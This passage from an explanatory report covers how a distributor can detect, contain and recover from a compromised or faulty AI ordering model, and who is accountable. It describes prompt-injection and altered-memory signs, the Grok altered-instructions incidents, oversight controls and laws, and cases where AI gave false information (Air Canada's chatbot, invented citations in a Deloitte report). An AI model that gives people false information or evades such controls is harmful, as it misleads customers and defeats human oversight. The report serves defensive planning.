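| The ranking changes only when the model reads one document | Prompt injection | Remove the document and run the model again |
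| One employee's assistant gives different answers | Altered memory or different settings | Ask the same question from a new account |

These signs are not conclusive. An attacker who raises one supplier's orders by 1% a month can make a compromise look much like drift. The breakdown by supplier is the best protection against this, because ordinary drift should also affect similar products from other suppliers. Staff should also ask who gains from the error. A data fault can favour one supplier by accident, but it is less likely to keep doing so after staff correct the data.

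Statistics cannot show whether a person had permission to make a change. On three occasions in 2025, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, received answers from a version with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A customer who ran a reference set might have noticed all three, but would have needed xAI's records to tell the unauthorised changes from the mistake.

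## Responding to a suspected fault and deciding who is responsible

The distributor usually has to act on an alarm before anyone knows the cause. Suppose staff find on a Monday morning that last week's orders to one supplier were about 10% too large, and that the model's answers to several reference questions have changed although its recorded version has not. The cause could be an attack, an unannounced update or a fault at the provider, and staff have only until noon, when the next orders go out, to decide what to do.

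### When to stop the software

Most alarms are false, so stopping all automatic ordering every time would be expensive. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

chance that the fault is real × daily loss if it continues > daily cost of ordering without the software

Suppose a compromised model would cost the distributor $30,000 a day, and ordering without it costs an extra $2,000 a day. The distributor should stop the software if the chance of a real fault is above 2,000 / 30,000, or about 6.7%. In the earlier example, only about 4% of first alarms were real, so after a first alarm the distributor could hold only the suspicious supplier's orders while staff run a second, independent test. A planner can work out those orders by hand in under two hours a day, at about ten orders a day and ten minutes each. If the second test also raises an alarm, the chance of a real fault is about 67%, which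 is high enough to stop the software. An agent that emails customers should stop at the first alarm, because a short delay does little harm and nobody can recall an email.

Switching off the model may not stop its orders, since some may already be waiting in another program. The NSA guidance advises organisations to have a way to block suspicious users immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all incoming connections to the AI system. This keeps an intruder out but doesn't stop orders already on their way to a supplier. The distributor also needs a switch in its purchasing system that holds every order the AI has drafted. The AI must not have permission to change the switch, and the planner on duty must be allowed to use it without first getting a director's approval.

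Before repairing anything, staff should copy the logs, the model files, the settings, any saved memories and the documents the model read. Installing a clean version over the suspect one could destroy the only evidence of what happened. The NSA guidance recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. Staff should also pause automatic deletion and ask the provider to keep its records. They need to replace any passwords and keys the software could reach.

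### Ordering without the model

The distributor still needs stock while the software is off. At ten minutes an order, working out all 1,000 weekly orders by hand would take about 167 hours, more than a full week's work for four planners. A more realistic fallback is to set the 900 routine orders with a simple formula, such as average sales over the last eight weeks, and have planners work out the 100 promotion orders by hand, which would take about 17 hours.

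Some orders can wait. If the distributor has 1,200 cases of a product available and sells 100 a day, it has enough for 12 days. With a lead time of five days, it can put off the order for up to seven.

Switching to a simple fallback forecast can cost more than leaving faulty software on. In the festival example, the lowest expected cost rises in proportion to the uncertainty in demand. If the fallback increases the standard deviation from 200 cases to 300, that cost rises from $508 to about $763, whereas leaving the software on with a forecast 20% too high would cost $701. The fallback also fails if it uses the same bad data, so staff should calculate it from the original till records or invoices.

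A company has to practise its fallback to find out whether it works. The spreadsheet may contain last year's minimum orders, or the only person who knew how to use the supplier's ordering website may have left. Planners may need 15 minutes an order instead of 10, which would raise the total for 1,000 orders from 167 hours to 250. The distributor could run one warehouse on the fallback for a day every few months and record how long the work takes and how many orders go wrong.

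A general plan for cyberattacks may not cover a suspected fault in an AI system. The security team may not treat a run of strange orders as an incident, since nothing may have been stolen and every computer may be working. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists incident response among the gaps it expects in smaller companies' preparations for EU rules. It argues that a company needs evidence that it knows what to do when a high-risk AI system produces risky or unexplained outputs.

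### Restoring a verified version

The NSA guidance recommends preparing to return quickly to the "last known good state" if an update causes problems or somebody compromises the system. The most recent backup may contain the same fault, because a cumulative-sum alarm can take eight weeks to detect a lasting error. Staff should restore the last version that passed the full set of checks, along with its template, settings and software packages, and confirm that the hashes match. After an attack, they also have to close the attacker's way in, or the attacker can alter the restored version too.

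If the model runs on a provider's computers, the distributor can't restore the earlier version itself. The distributor can ask the provider for that version or switch to another model, but a replacement that nobody has tested on the distributor's quotations may be no safer than the suspect one.

### Tracing the orders

Restoring the model changes only its future recommendations. A purchase order that a supplier has accepted is normally a contract, and the supplier may already have bought materials or increased production. If the distributor signed a one-year contract with supplier B because the faulty model ranked it first, a correct ranking the next day doesn't cancel the contract.

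Staff therefore need to find every decision the fault may have affected. In this invented case, the software last gave its usual answers to the reference set three weeks ago. It has recommended about 3,000 orders since then, including 150 from the suspicious supplier. Each of those 150 should have been worth $4,000 but was 10% too large, for a total of $60,000 in unwanted goods.

| Where the order is now | Orders | Unwanted goods | What staff can do |
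|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | 10 | $4,000 | Correct the quantity |
| Accepted but not shipped | 40 | $16,000 | Ask the supplier to reduce it |
| On its way | 20 | $8,000 | Find space, or arrange a return |
| In the warehouse | 80 | $32,000 | Order less next time |

Even if the supplier agrees to every reduction, $40,000 of unwanted goods remains. This may be a small problem for ordinary cups, because the distributor can reduce its next order of each product, but custom-printed cups may be a total loss.

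The table assumes that each order was for a different product. If the software ordered the same product every week, surplus from the first order may already have reduced the second, and adding up the excess quantities would count some cases twice. Staff can avoid this by starting from the stock level from three weeks ago and replaying the orders in sequence with the verified model. They should also look for shortages and for suppliers that lost business. The fault may have started before the last successful test if that test did not include the kind of order the fault affects.

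If the fault caused any product to run out, staff should also correct or mark the sales data for those weeks before the model is next retrained.

### Telling suppliers and customers

Suppliers need the order numbers, the corrected quantities and a deadline for replying. Staff should telephone a contact they already know, because an attacker who has reached the company's systems may be able to read or imitate its emails. They should not accuse the supplier that gained from the fault, because it may know nothing about it. Customers whose deliveries will be late need a new date, and those who received a false message need to know which message to ignore. The provider should hear about the fault early, since other customers may have reported the same thing. If the incident exposed personal data, EU data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to inform the regulator, unless the breach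 is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Conditions for restarting

Managers should set the conditions for restarting in advance, because planners working overtime will want the software back as soon as possible. The distributor might require that:

- staff have found the cause, or at least closed every way in that they know of
- the restored files match their recorded hashes
- the reference set gives its usual answers, including for the affected supplier
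- the model has made recommendations for a week while the fallback placed the real orders
- a named person has approved the restart in writing

A week of trial recommendations can reveal a large fault but not a small one. The 10% shift in this supplier's orders would show up within a week, but detecting a 1% shift at three standard errors would take about 2,000 orders, or 40 weeks. The distributor can't reasonably wait that long, so it should restart with lower order limits and keep watching that supplier's total.

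### Who do managers think is responsible?

In a 2026 Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, about a quarter said the employee using an AI tool should answer for its consequential mistakes. Another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure. These figures come from Entrepreneur, which reports only rounded numbers.

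Respondents may have disagreed because they imagined different mistakes, such as a planner approving an absurd order or a vendor releasing a faulty update, so most of them aren't necessarily wrong. But if people in one company disagree like this, each may expect somebody else to deal with the alarm.

Other surveys found similar divisions. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports one by the tax-software company Avalara, in which 23% of respondents said that nobody was responsible when an AI agent failed, or that it was unclear who was. Another 22% named the vendor where the contract said so, and 16% named the executive who had approved the investment. In a survey by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, the most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%. The surveys gave respondents different answer choices, so their percentages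 are not directly comparable.

In the Avalara survey, 42% of contracts shared liability between vendor and customer, and 38% made the vendor fully liable for an agent's errors. Such clauses may help the distributor recover money, but planners who suspect a fault still need to know whom to contact. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers in the UK and US in which a third didn't know whom to contact about an AI problem.

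### An owner for the model and an owner for each decision

Naming one person as the owner of an AI system, as Wiles recommends for agents, does not settle who is responsible for a particular order. In the blog post *Who gets the blame?*, Savine asks separately who authorised an agent's scope and who accepted its output as the basis for a decision.

At the distributor, the model's owner would be responsible for its version, tests, monitoring and limits, and would decide when to stop and restart it. The decision's owner would be responsible for deciding whether the distributor should buy these goods in this quantity.

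| What happened | Model's owner | Decision's owner |
|---|---|---|
| A planner approved 900 cases although past sales never exceeded 550 | Explains why the software did not flag the order | Explains why she approved it |
| Somebody altered the model, and each order looked normal | Explains how the change got past the checks | May have had no reasonable way to notice |
| The software sent a bad order below the limit for automatic approval | Explains the error | Is the manager who allowed such orders to go out unreviewed |

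When software places an order automatically, the decision owner is the manager who chose to let it do so. That manager needs to know how often such orders go wrong. The decision owner and the model's owner also need the authority to act. If the model's owner can't switch the model off, or a planner will lose her bonus for rejecting an order, the company has made someone responsible for a mistake without giving them a fair chance to prevent it.

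### The EU's rules on oversight

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act calls a company that uses an AI system a deployer and the company that develops or brands it a provider. The paper-cup distributor is a deployer, although the Act uses "distributor" to mean a company that supplies AI systems.

The EU AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override their outputs, stop them safely and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest standard, since people in experiments missed serious flaws even when every task carried a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias,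 and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Providers can mention the bias in the manual, but deployers decide how much time a planner has for each order.

The deployer has duties of its own. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to its instructions
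- stop using it, and inform the provider or seller and the authorities, if it has reason to think that proper use may create a risk covered by the Act
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list of sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

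Most supply-chain forecasts will probably never come under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data-law site, lists the eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Ordering paper cups falls under none of these. In critical infrastructure, the Act covers only AI that works as a safety component. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, software that forecasts energy demand for an electricity grid is not high-risk, because separate systems handle safety. The Commission published its guidelines on this classification as a draft in May 2026, so details may change, but the final version is unlikely to treat a forecast for cups more strictly than one for electricity.

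Other software in the same warehouse may be high-risk. A system that assigns shifts based on workers' past behaviour, or evaluates their performance, falls under the AI Act's employment category, and the company will have to tell workers before using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure. An unwanted delivery of cups would probably not qualify, even if it cost the company a lot of money.

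If the distributor operates in the EU, it already has a duty regarding its staff's AI literacy. This duty has applied since February 2025 to companies that use AI at work, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the 2026 regulation softened this to taking measures to support its development.

### US bank guidance

American banks have long had more specific advice on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

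The guidance covers statistical models and conventional AI but excludes agents and generative AI, including language models. It would cover a bank's forecasting model but not a language model that ranks the bank's suppliers. The regulators still expect banks to cover excluded tools in their general risk management. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators also plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

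The distributor could borrow the idea of "effective challenge" from the guidance, although the guidance is written for banks. Effective challenge means critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. A junior planner who reports to the person who bought the software may meet only the first condition. The guidance also advises banks to validate and monitor models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

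### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have required directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company since the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors may be personally liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Either failure is enough under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Stone v. Ritter*, although an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, joins the two conditions with "and".

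Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, which the courts take to include a bad-faith failure of oversight. Such a failure is hard for shareholders to prove because they must show that it was sustained or systematic. Ordering 400 cases of cups too many would fall well short, as would one expensive mistake by a well-supervised system. Directors would be at greater risk if they knew that an AI controlled most of the company's purchasing, received repeated warnings that somebody had tampered with it, and deliberately ignored them.

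The Mondaq article argues that boards need a company-wide view of AI risk and that checks in individual departments are not enough. This is a lawyer's application of *Caremark* to AI, and law firms sell advice on the subject. Still, a regular report to the board on incidents, overrides and untested systems would take little effort and would be evidence that the directors had tried to oversee AI risk.

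### Air Canada and Deloitte

Few of these rules cover ordinary purchasing, so a company that acts on a wrong AI output is more likely to face a claim under its contracts or for negligence. Two well-known cases concern information that organisations gave to other people with the help of software.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$812,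 including interest and fees.

Under the ruling, a company is responsible for its website's answers even if software wrote them. But the ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. It does not establish whether Air Canada could recover the money from a vendor. It also does not establish whether the chatbot was a language model, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The ruling does not mean that a company must honour every mistaken price. A traveller could reasonably believe in a bereavement discount, but someone who saw a new device at 85% off might well have suspected an error, and courts may treat that buyer differently.

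In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the final instalment of a government contract, worth about A$440,000, to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, had noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. The government said the report's main findings and recommendations had not changed.

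Deloitte, not the developer of GPT-4o, refunded money to the client. But this was a commercial settlement, so no court decided whether Deloitte had been negligent or what it would have owed if the government had lost money by relying on the report. Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, and the refund does not show which of its employees should have caught them. The government department had also accepted and published the report before an outsider checked the references.
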